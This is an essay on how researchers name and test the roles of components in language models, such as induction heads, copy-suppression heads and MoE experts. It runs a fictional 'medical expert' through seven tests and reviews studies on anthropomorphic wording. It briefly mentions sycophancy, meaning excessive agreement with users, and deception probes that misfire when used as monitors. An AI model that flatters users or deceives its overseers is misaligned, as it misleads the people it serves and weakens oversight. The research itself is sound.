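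Copy suppression also explains "anti-induction" heads, which Olsson and colleagues had found to lower the score of the next token in a repeated sequence. Researchers using different tests had therefore given the same behaviour two names. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 had the highest score for both anti-induction and copy suppression.

"Copy suppression" is a better name than "negative name mover" because it lets readers predict what the head does in sentences that don't mention people. But nearly a quarter of the head's effect is still unexplained, and McDougall and colleagues can't say exactly when suppression happens or how strong it will be. They also found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and weaker signs in the Pythia models, but didn't work out the mechanism in those models.

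### Heads that take over

In the intact model, name movers contribute more to the right answer than any other heads. Yet when Wang and colleagues removed all three, the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%, a result that on its own would make name movers seem unimportant.

Other heads made up the difference. Wang and colleagues chose eight of them, using a threshold they acknowledged was arbitrary, and called them backup name movers. Only four had closely resembled name movers beforehand. Of the other four, two had copied both names equally, one had favoured "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

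The "backup" heads don't have to detect that anything is missing, unlike the understudy their name suggests, who waits for the lead actor to fall ill. McDougall and colleagues found that these heads attend less to a name when the name movers have already copied it, and that this reduction disappears without the name movers. The two negative heads also account for 39% of the recovery, because they suppress "Mary" less when other heads predict it less strongly.

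Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 can compensate for missing heads because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network. The Pythia models were trained without dropout and still show some copy suppression, so this form of recovery doesn't seem to depend on dropout.

Backup heads also contribute in other text. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* found that head 10.2, one of the eight backup heads, matters for two unrelated tasks, completing web addresses and copying digits (as in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8"). Several heads can do the same task, and what each contributes to it depends on which others are running.

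### Copying tokens and copying words

A test with random tokens can't find heads that copy whole words, because random tokens don't form words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

One of their examples is "waxwing", a bird whose name the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Suppose the word appears once and the model is about to write it again. A head that copies single tokens should only help with "w", while a head that carries the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one step later. The researchers therefore took each head's output from just before the second "w", patched it into a prompt where the first "waxwing" was missing, and measured

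concept-copying score = P("ax" after "w", with patch) − P("ax" after "w", without patch)

averaged over 1,024 names and other terms. For token copying, they used random tokens and measured the probability of the first one. The two scores picked out mostly different heads. Token copiers attend to the next token, and concept copiers attend to the end of the next word.

Removing the top concept copiers from Llama-2-7b damaged its ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms, but not its ability to copy word for word. Removing the top token copiers ruined its copying of nonsense but left the meaning-based tasks intact, completing a double dissociation. The model could still copy lists of English words after losing either group, presumably because the other group was enough.

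Without 32 of its token copiers, the model paraphrased text that it should have copied. For example, "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" became "I have reread my comments on his lines". Feucht and colleagues compare this to a patient with a brain injury who read "canary" as "parrot". Their term "dual route" comes from this comparison, since psychologists use it for reading by sound and by meaning.

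The division isn't complete. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b has the third-highest token-copying score but also attends to the ends of words. The researchers suggest that some heads may copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word. The separation was weaker for single-token words, and the effects of removing token copiers were less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

### Roles that change during training

Some of the concept copiers in OLMo-2-7b had high token-copying scores earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt similarly found that many function-vector heads in their models began as induction heads, and they found none that changed in the other direction. A label that fits a head halfway through training may therefore be wrong by the end.

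Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed all 1,024 heads of OLMo-7B through 40 snapshots and the finished model. They recorded which heads contributed when the model completed facts such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa", and gave each head a role:

- General heads contribute throughout the sentence.
- Entity heads contribute to the subject and the answer.
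- Relation heads contribute to answers of one kind, such as capital cities.
- Fact heads contribute to a particular answer.

General heads kept their role from one snapshot to the next 95% of the time, but fact heads did so only 48% of the time. Fact heads often became inactive or turned into relation heads.

Some of this turnover probably comes from the definitions. A relation head's average contribution to the answers of that kind must exceed 0.1. If a relation has 17 facts with one-token answers, a head that contributes to one of them scores 1/17 ≈ 0.06 and is at most a fact head. If it contributes to two, it scores 0.12 and becomes a relation head, so one extra fact can change its label.

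Hakimi and colleagues also report an overlap of only 0.2 between the fact heads in the last snapshot and those in the finished model. That snapshot was taken after 838 billion tokens, however, and the finished model was trained on 2.7 trillion, so the heads had plenty of time to change.

Feed-forward layers kept their roles more consistently. But the researchers treated each layer as one component, and they note that a layer can look stable and general while its neurons change.

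### What heads do in ordinary text

In May 2026 Anthropic released a tool for examining attention heads across a broad range of text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku and describes four cases in detail.

The chosen induction head was a looser version of the original. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hadn't appeared before. It was matching the vowel sound at the end of the line. It then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads matched words across languages, or matched "aunt" with "uncle".

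Another head already had a label from earlier research, which found that it helps calculate the width of a line of text. It also has two unrelated functions, connecting the parts of long words and connecting the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". It attends strongly between year tokens only for years up to 1986, a cutoff that wasn't apparent from the examples. The head's internal activity formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, so the researchers are fairly confident that it is polysemantic.

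They add that a head can be polysemantic without superposition because it can write to the residual stream in many directions and use different ones for different tasks. A neuron writes in only one direction, so later components can't distinguish its meanings without information from other neurons.

Earlier research also identified an "answer selection" head, which copies the label of the correct option in multiple-choice questions. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. It seems to copy whatever the model has marked as relevant, including the next speaker in a dialogue. The researchers guess that this is one general behaviour, but they haven't described it precisely enough to test.

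The label "odd-one-out detector" passes a strict test for the last head but describes little of what the head does. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one was foreign, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. But in ordinary text, many of the head's examples didn't clearly fit this pattern, and some weren't about places.

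A head's label can be too narrow in different ways. The line-width head performs several separate functions, while the answer-selection head probably performs a single function that is broader than its label. These four heads were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often labels are inaccurate.

### Which parts of the names held up

| Name | What held up | On which inputs | What did not |
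|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | finds a match and copies what came next | repeated random tokens; ordinary text, with looser matches | the assumption that every high-scoring head uses the two-head mechanism |
| Name mover | copies the name it attends to | names in general, judging by its weights | the idea that only these heads can copy names |
| Negative name mover | lowers the score of a word that other parts are copying | most of one head's effect on web text | the restriction to names |
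| Backup name mover | helps the right name when name movers are missing | sentences like the one about Mary and John | the idea of a head held in reserve |
| Token or concept copier | copies tokens or whole words | lists of words and nonsense, most clearly in three of four models | a complete division between the two |
| Line-width head | connects one line break to an earlier one | text with line breaks | the idea that this is its only job |

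In most of these cases, the operation in a head's name, such as copying or suppressing, applied to a wider range of text than the subject, such as names or multiple-choice answers. One likely reason is that researchers can check an operation partly in the weights, which are the same for every input, but usually take the subject from the sentences they chose to test.

What a head contributes to an answer depends on the components that use its output as well as on its own operation. In the sentence about the store, GPT-2 small's induction heads contribute to "Mary" by helping later heads avoid "John", which no one would expect from the name "induction".

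## How to test whether a role name is true of a part

A label for an attention head can be right about the operation and wrong about the subject, so passing one test can't confirm a whole name. Someone who calls a component a medical expert could be making any of seven claims, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| It responds more to medicine than to other things. | Compare its activity on different texts. | ratio of the two rates |
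| Its output carries medical information. | Train a probe on the output. | accuracy above a baseline |
| The model needs it for medicine. | Ablate it. | loss of accuracy, compared with ablating similar components |
| It is enough for medicine, alone or with a few others. | Ablate everything else. | faithfulness |
| It serves only medicine. | Ablate it and test other subjects. | difference between the losses |
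| The description holds for new inputs. | Try texts on which rival descriptions disagree. | correct predictions |
| No other explanation fits. | Look for rivals that pass the same tests. | number of rivals left |

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that refuses harmful requests to explain why the order matters. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activity, researchers may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, they may claim that effect for the prompts they tested, but not that they have found the only mechanism behind refusal.

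We can apply all seven tests to expert 12, the fictional "medical expert", using invented results. After each test, we give the strongest sentence that the results would support.

### Selective response

Expert 12 runs on 80% of the tokens in medical passages and 20% of other tokens, a ratio of four.

The researcher first has to rule out chance. If a model has 1,000 experts and she accepts any preference that has a 5% probability of arising by chance, about 50 experts will seem to prefer medicine even if none does. Neuroscientists demonstrated this problem in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in a scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration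 with a BERT model that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Some patterns in its activity still correlated with whether a film review was positive. A standard correction should remove these correlations.

A real correlation between a part's activity and a feature can also have an uninteresting cause. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied brain research methods to a simulation of the chip in an early Atari console, a chip that engineers understand completely. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but none of them was directly involved in setting it. The pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.

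If expert 12's higher rate on medical passages remains after the correction and appears again in fresh texts, the researcher can write, "Expert 12 runs four times as often on tokens in medical passages as on other tokens."

### Readable information

Next she trains a probe to predict a drug's type, such as antibiotic or painkiller, from expert 12's output. The probe is right 90% of the time.

However, the probe may have done the learning itself. If the output identifies the drug, a flexible probe can memorise a list of names and types. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. In a control task, each word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. Then

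selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tried this with parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe's accuracy on the real labels is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn random labels almost as well.

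Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks important. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may make it easier to identify each word, which helps with both tasks.

A control task has to leave open any shortcut that a probe might take on the real task. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes had to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from some positions than from others, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

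*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can learn random labels. One of the paper's methods scored 74% on a control task, which made the method look unselective, but another test had pointed to the opposite conclusion.

Another useful baseline is the same network with random weights. The researchers behind *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared trained models with 100 randomised copies. If b out of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, then

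p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

For example, if 7 out of 100 do as well, p = 8/101 ≈ 0.08, which is above the usual limit of 0.05.

They tried three probing tasks:

- **Sentiment.** At every layer of BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive did far better than guessing. Yet no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.
- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.
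- **Geography.** Probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places. Here the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's last layers did clearly better than random ones.

The sentiment result shows that a probe doing better than guessing is poor evidence that the trained layers computed anything about sentiment. A word like "terrible" still has its own pattern after passing through random layers, and a probe can learn to recognise it. The result doesn't rule out that BERT's activity contains information about sentiment.

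Suppose a probe for types of drug scores 90% on expert 12's output, well above its 60% on a control task and 70% when the model's weights are random. But a probe on the expert's *input* scores 89%. The researcher can then write, "Expert 12's output carries information about types of drug, nearly all of which was already available in its input."

### Necessity

To find out whether the model depends on expert 12, a researcher ablates it by replacing its output with zeros. The model's score on a medical exam falls from 70% to 61%. When she instead ablates other experts in the layer that run as often as expert 12, the score falls to 69% on average.

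The result depends on what she puts in place of the output:

| Kind of ablation | Replacement | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | everything, including what never varies |
| Mean | the component's average output on a set of reference texts | what varies across those texts |
| Resample, or patched | the component's output on another text | what differs between the two texts |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also tests a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible.

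*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral replacement for a component's output. Suppose one number in that output is 10 on ordinary text and 11 on medical text. Later layers have only received numbers from 10 to 11, so zeroing gives them a value that never occurred in training, which may disrupt how the network handles text on every subject. Replacing the number with 10.5, its mean over an even mixture of the two kinds of text, removes only the difference between them.

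Mean ablation can also mislead. If all the reference texts are medical, the mean is 11, and the ablation removes nothing that distinguishes medicine from other subjects. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats this as an advantage for studying a narrow task, but the result then depends on the choice of texts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes resampling as probably the most principled method, because every replacement is activity that occurs naturally in the network.

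The effect of choosing zeroing over mean ablation is hard to predict. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeroing did so much damage that the researchers had to keep more components in their circuits. In the image networks of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), zeroing did less damage than replacing activations with their mean. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), the two methods gave similar results. Ablating five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered arithmetic scores by 60% with zeros and 55% with means.

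The result can also depend on where the code inserts the zeros. An attention layer mixes the outputs of its heads just before adding them to the residual stream, and it is easy to insert the zeros after this step, where they remove a little of every head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared the five heads that seemed most important by this method with the five found by zeroing each head before the mixing, and no head was in both groups. On new data, zeroing the second group did more harm than zeroing any of 1,000 matched control sets.

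If removing a component has only a small effect, that doesn't prove the component is unimportant, because others can take over, as the backup heads did for the name movers. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing any one of four heads lowered accuracy on a test task from 84% to between 60% and 83%, but removing all four lowered it to 15%. Removing four other heads from the same layer did not lower accuracy.

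With mean ablation, the model scores 63% on the exam without expert 12, instead of 61%, and the score for the comparison experts is still 69%. So she can write, "The model answers more questions correctly on this medical exam with expert 12 than without it."

### Sufficiency

A model may need a component that can do very little by itself. Hanna and colleagues measured the faithfulness of their circuits, and the same measure can be applied to a single component.

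Suppose the exam score is 25%, no better than guessing, when the researcher replaces the output of every expert in the model with its mean. Restoring expert 12 alone raises it to 27%:

faithfulness = (27 − 25) / (70 − 25) ≈ 0.04

She then restores other experts, starting with the most helpful, and needs 300 of them to reach 0.85.

A high faithfulness score can mislead for two reasons. The whole model scores 1, so a large circuit will score well whether or not it explains anything. Mean ablation also preserves information that all the questions share. If every question has four options, the ablated components may still signal that the answer should be a letter, so the circuit's score may partly reflect a step it doesn't perform.

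The evidence supports this sentence: "Expert 12 and 300 other experts can together produce most of the model's performance on this exam, but expert 12 can't do so alone."

### Finding a fact and changing it

Causal tracing is another way to test sufficiency. Researchers damage the input, then restore some of the undamaged activity and see whether the answer comes back. In one example, a model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". With noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. If restoring the feed-forward outputs around one layer brought it back to, say, 0.4, then

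tracing effect = (0.4 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) ≈ 0.43

The layers with the largest effect might seem to store the fact, and so to be the best place to change it. ROME rewrites a fact by editing the weights of one feed-forward block, in a layer chosen from average tracing results.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers, then used ROME at each of those layers to make the model give a false answer. In most layers, the tracing effect and the edit's success were almost uncorrelated. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13).

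The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. But ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. The other experiments are more convincing. Across four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

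Hase and colleagues still think tracing is informative. It helped show that early and middle feed-forward blocks matter for recalling facts, particularly at the last token of the subject. But finding where a model carries information about a fact does not show where an edit can override it.

Later work suggests that even a successful edit doesn't show where a fact was stored. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a single set of weights whose removal would undo many different edits. In GPT-2 XL, removing 10% of the weights in the edited matrix made the original fact more likely than the edited one again in 82% of ROME edits, tested on facts that had not been used to choose the weights. Across three models and two editing methods, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%. Removing one set of weights could hardly have put so many unrelated facts back, so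 the edits must have only suppressed the facts, which were still in the model.

Tracing results for a single fact also vary with the wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located "Paris" at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. But *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that tracing and edit success pointed to the same broad region, both in ordinary language models and in ones that learn by filling in blanks. These findings are compatible if tracing can identify a region that matters for facts in general, but not the layer that holds a particular fact.

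### Specificity

A component can be necessary for medicine because it is necessary for everything. The researcher therefore tests other subjects, and also ablates expert 30, which receives a large share of legal text:

| | Medicine | Law | Botany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 70% | 68% | 64% |
| Without expert 12 | 63% | 67% | 56% |
| Without expert 30 | 69% | 60% | 63% |

This is a double dissociation between medicine and law. If she had ablated only expert 12, the result might have meant only that the medical exam was more sensitive to damage of any kind. The opposite result for expert 30 makes that unlikely. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) combines this design with a random control. The researchers ablate heads sensitive to an argument's content, heads sensitive to its abstract form, and five random selections of the same size.

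The botany column counts against the medical label, because ablating expert 12 does at least as much harm there as it does on medicine. The researcher would have missed this if she had tested only law. Such tests show specificity only relative to the alternatives the researcher tried. The five arithmetic heads in Llama-3.1-8B pass one such comparison, because ablating them lowered scores on a general test by only 1%.

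Jonas and Kording's study of a microprocessor shows that even a clean dissociation can suggest the wrong role for a part. They removed the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games.

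A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong and another needed only for Space Invaders would meet the definition of a double dissociation. But Jonas and Kording call the conclusion that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor" grossly misleading. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and one game may happen to depend on an operation that another doesn't use. Jonas and Kording think removing parts would be more informative if each test isolated a single operation. A medical exam, like a video game, combines several operations, such as reading, remembering and choosing between options.

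For now, the strongest sentence is: "Ablating expert 12 lowers the model's scores in medicine and botany, but hardly affects law."

### New inputs

The botany result fits the rival description of expert 12 as a detector of Latin and Greek terms. The researcher therefore tries texts on which the two descriptions disagree:

| Text | Prediction if it responds to medicine | Prediction if it responds to Latin and Greek terms | Tokens on which expert 12 runs |
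|---|---|---|---|
| Medical articles | high | high | 80% |
| The same articles in plain English | high | low | 27% |
| Technical descriptions of plants | low | high | 74% |

She also rewrites the medical exam in plain English, and ablating expert 12 now costs the model only 1 point.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found real labels that fail in this way. They studied SAE features in Llama 3.1 that another language model had described. One feature, "mentions of coffee and related terms", behaved as described. It was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

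A different feature in a later layer, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". Ronge and colleagues suppressed it while the model completed a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally wrote "coffin", but with the feature suppressed it used words like "casket". The feature evidently had to do with the letters "coff". A researcher who tested it only on sentences about drinks could have confirmed the wrong description both by recording the feature's activity and by intervening on it.

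Other labels were wrong in different ways. A feature described as "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was not active on "coffee" alone, but was active after "cup of", even when the next word was "poison". Another feature, labelled as being about climate change, was active on more than 96% of tokens.

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so we can't tell how common such failures are. They also acknowledge that the problem may sometimes be the automatic descriptions rather than the features. For example, "words containing 'coff'" might be a good label.

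Expert 12 also needs a new label, one that no longer mentions medicine. The researcher can write, "Expert 12 runs much more often on text full of Latin and Greek terms, and it helps the model answer exam questions that contain them."

### Uniqueness

More than one description of a part can pass all the tests so far. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing descriptions in networks small enough to search thoroughly. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons learned "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program could compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking whether the first is true without the second or the second without the first.

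They searched in two directions:

1. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then assigned a logical operation to each neuron in a circuit, and found an average of 536 assignments per circuit that were consistent with the neurons' activity.
2. They started from two algorithms and looked for neurons that matched each step, checking each match by exchanging activity between inputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

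The totals may exaggerate the problem, since two circuits that differ by a single neuron count as separate explanations. The fact that two different algorithms both passed is more worrying, because the check used interventions and not just correlations.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network, from a median of 38 interpreted circuits with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. But it fell when the network had to learn several operations at once, at least up to four operations. A language model is vastly larger but also has vastly more to learn, so we can't tell from these experiments how many explanations of it would fit. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

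*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which several explanations fit the same model. Components A and B both copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A or only B reproduces the model perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because they are the same size. Ablating either component alone changes nothing, so neither would appear to matter in a necessity test.

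Intervening on single components in more ways can distinguish between competing explanations. If the input is 0 and we set A to 1, the output becomes 1. The explanation that uses only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. The same test on B rules out the explanation that uses only A, leaving the one that includes both. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations.

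In our example, a colleague suggests that expert 12 responds to any rare word that the model splits into many tokens. Most Latin and Greek terms are rare words of this kind, so his description also fits all the researcher's results. Until one of them tests other rare words, such as Welsh place names, the strongest claim the results support is that expert 12 runs much more often on text full of Latin and Greek terms, or perhaps of rare words in general, and that it helps the model answer exam questions that contain them.

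### When a partial description is enough

Someone could object that no explanation in science would pass all seven tests. Méloux and colleagues take this objection seriously and point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which use different quantities and make identical predictions. If an explanation lets us predict and control a model, it may not need to be the only one.

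*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that there is no single correct explanation of a network, because the right kind of description depends on its purpose. It doesn't demand statistical tests for exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses. But a useful description still needs to be compared with a baseline, because its apparent usefulness could be luck. These checks often take little compute. Twenty random comparisons can give a p-value below 0.05, and some baselines don't require training another model.

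People who believe that a network carries out one particular algorithm have more reason to care about uniqueness, because their evidence has to rule out the alternatives. Simplicity can help them choose between algorithms, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi have argued, but not between A and B in the example above.

The number of tests a description must pass therefore depends on how people want to use it. The last sentence about expert 12 is incomplete, but it predicts when the expert will run. An engineer who wants a smaller model for legal work could reasonably try deleting expert 12 on that basis. Somebody who took "medical expert" literally might delete it to stop the model from giving medical advice, but the model would still score 63% on the medical exam.

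## How role names affect researchers, and how to word a claim

It is hard to tell how often role names lead researchers into mistakes, such as deleting a "medical expert" to stop medical advice, because researchers rarely explain in their papers why they chose one experiment over another. There is better evidence on how often researchers use human-like wording, and some evidence on how it affects other readers.

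### How common human-like wording is

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *ANTHROSCORE*, introduced an automatic measure of it. Their program takes a sentence about a piece of technology, blanks out the phrase that names it, and has a language model estimate which pronouns would fit the blank. The score is

A = log (P_human / P_non-human)

where P_human is the total probability of pronouns such as "he" and "she", and P_non-human is that of pronouns such as "it". Suppose the sentence is "The model struggles with long texts". If "he" and "she" together get a probability of 0.30 in place of "the model", and "it" gets 0.10, the ratio is 3 and A is about 1.1. A score of 0 means that both kinds of pronoun fit equally well.

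To check the measure, two of the researchers read 400 blanked sentences without seeing the scores. The sentences they judged human-like were more likely to have above-average scores. But most sentences in research papers are not very human-like. The average score in a random sample was −3.28, which means "it" was about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she" to fill the blank.

Cheng and colleagues scored about 600,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics, and 55,000 in computational linguistics, for anthropomorphism. Average scores rose in both collections between 2007 and 2023, and papers about language models scored higher than others. News headlines about the research scored higher still.

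Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, counted abstracts with at least one sentence that scored above 0 for anthropomorphism. The share of such abstracts in computer science rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024, and it reached 48% among papers that mention large language models. In computational linguistics, interpretability was one of the three topics with the highest shares.

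These figures include a lot of harmless wording, such as the standard technical terms "learn" and "train", which are among the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences. More importantly, AnthroScore can't detect role labels. It blanks out the name before scoring, so "the medical expert handles drug names" and "sub-network 12 handles drug names" would get the same score. The researchers also searched for words like "model", "system" and "network", not for parts such as heads or experts. Their results therefore show that sentences describing models in human terms have become more common, but they don't measure how components are named.

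### Does wording change what people believe?

Chen, Dharmasiri and Kim (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested a role label for a whole model. They randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. People who saw the "companion" video believed more strongly that the models could do things like remember or have intentions. A second experiment with 604 people gave the same result, but the effect on how much people relied on a model's answers was more complicated.

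Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, measured trust instead of belief and found a much smaller effect. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two shopping assistants. Each of the 954 participants saw one product in a pair described in human-like terms and the other in neutral terms, and chose the one they would trust more. When choosing for themselves, participants picked the product described in human-like terms 51% of the time, which is not significantly different from half.

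In the first study, people chose products described with words about thinking, such as "know" and "believe", 56.5% of the time. This preference probably had more to do with the products than with the words. In the second study, the researchers used such words for different products, and the figure fell to 49.8%. The original products remained popular with a different kind of human-like wording.

The two sets of experiments are compatible, since a person can believe that a program remembers things without trusting it more. Inie and colleagues also made people choose between two products, and some said they distrusted both.

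Experiments on metaphors in general have also had mixed results. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky reported that readers favoured tougher policing when a text called crime a beast than when it called crime a virus. Gerard Steen and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect in 2014, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported it again in 2015. These results are too mixed to assume that a single word reliably changes how people reason.

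In a September 2026 overview, Freire and colleagues describe a study that is more relevant to the word "expert". People who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to accept its advice, while people who credited it with feelings were slightly less likely to. The study doesn't show that these beliefs affected whether people accepted the advice. But if they did, a name that suggests competence would be riskier than one that suggests emotion.

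None of these experiments tested interpretability researchers, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. A simple experiment could give two groups of researchers the same measurements, call the component "the medical expert" for one group and "expert 12" for the other, and ask each group what it would test next. If the name matters, the first group should propose more tests on medical questions, and fewer on other subjects such as botany, than the second.

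### Decisions that a name may have shaped

Without such an experiment, we have to rely on what researchers say guided them and on what we can infer from their choices.

The clearest case is a model whose designers chose the names before training it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this model, Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. The designers compiled a list of more than 33,000 named concepts, trained a program to label text with them, and built into the model a module that represents each concept as a direction. They then trained the model both to predict text and to match the labels.

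Nothing in training makes an MoE expert match its name, but in Steerling-8B, training pushes each direction towards the meaning of its label. This seems to reduce performance only modestly, since the model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The names can still mislead, because training fits each direction to whatever the labelling program marked as an example of the concept, including its mistakes, and part of the model's output comes from unnamed representations.

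Labels can also guide which features researchers adjust. Ronge and colleagues describe an experiment by Durmus and colleagues, who turned up a feature labelled "Neutrality and impartiality", which lowered the model's score on a test of social bias. The label presumably helped them pick this feature out of a very large number, and in this case the choice worked. But Ronge and colleagues point out that such labels come from the texts that activate a feature, not from its effect on the output. Durmus and colleagues advise treating the labels as hypotheses.

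A metaphor can suggest a hypothesis that evidence then fails to support. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, a blog post from 2023, favours comparing deep learning to human learning. The comparison suggests that models should benefit from a curriculum, with easy material before hard, but the writer had not yet seen a convincing demonstration that they do. The comparison did no harm, because he treated it as a reason to look for evidence.

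Critics also blame names for other researchers' choices. According to Freire and colleagues, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that calling a model's intermediate text its "reasoning" has led even experts to overestimate models and pursue questionable research. Ibrahim and Cheng suggest that the term "sycophancy", the usual name for excessive agreement with the user, encourages researchers to try remedies that would suit a person, such as prompts about independence. Both claims are plausible, but they are the critics' interpretations, and the researchers may have had other reasons for their choices.

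Names may also affect monitoring. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two existing deception probes on honest texts that look deceptive. In these texts, a model openly gave wrong answers as a game, spoke as a medieval peasant, translated a deceptive line, or recited one as an actor would. The probes often raised false alarms. The probes' designers had already acknowledged that they might detect topics related to deception instead of deception itself, but the name "deception probe" doesn't include that warning. Someone who chose one as a monitor because of its name would get false alarms when a model translated or acted out deceptive lines.

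It is harder to show that names influence what researchers choose to study. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an analysis will fail if it assumes the wrong basic units. For example, studying neurons one at a time reveals little if the network stores information in combinations of them. The name "expert" makes it natural to study one sub-network at a time and to sort its inputs by academic subject, which may be why so many studies began with subjects. This is only an inference. Experts are also easy to separate in a model's code, and text already sorted by subject is easy to find, so researchers might have done the same with a plainer name.

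There seems to be no documented case of a name leading researchers to prune the wrong part. In the experiment that kept only 12 of gpt-oss-20b's 32 experts in two late layers, for instance, the researchers chose which to keep by counting tokens and didn't need names.

### Why keep role names?

The word "computer" shows how a role name can help researchers. From the 1700s it meant a person who did calculations for a living. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* recounts that Alan Turing arrived at his 1936 model of computation by thinking about how such a person works through symbols on squared paper. From that role he derived an abstract machine that he could reason about mathematically, and the name doesn't lead people today to think that a computer is a human clerk.

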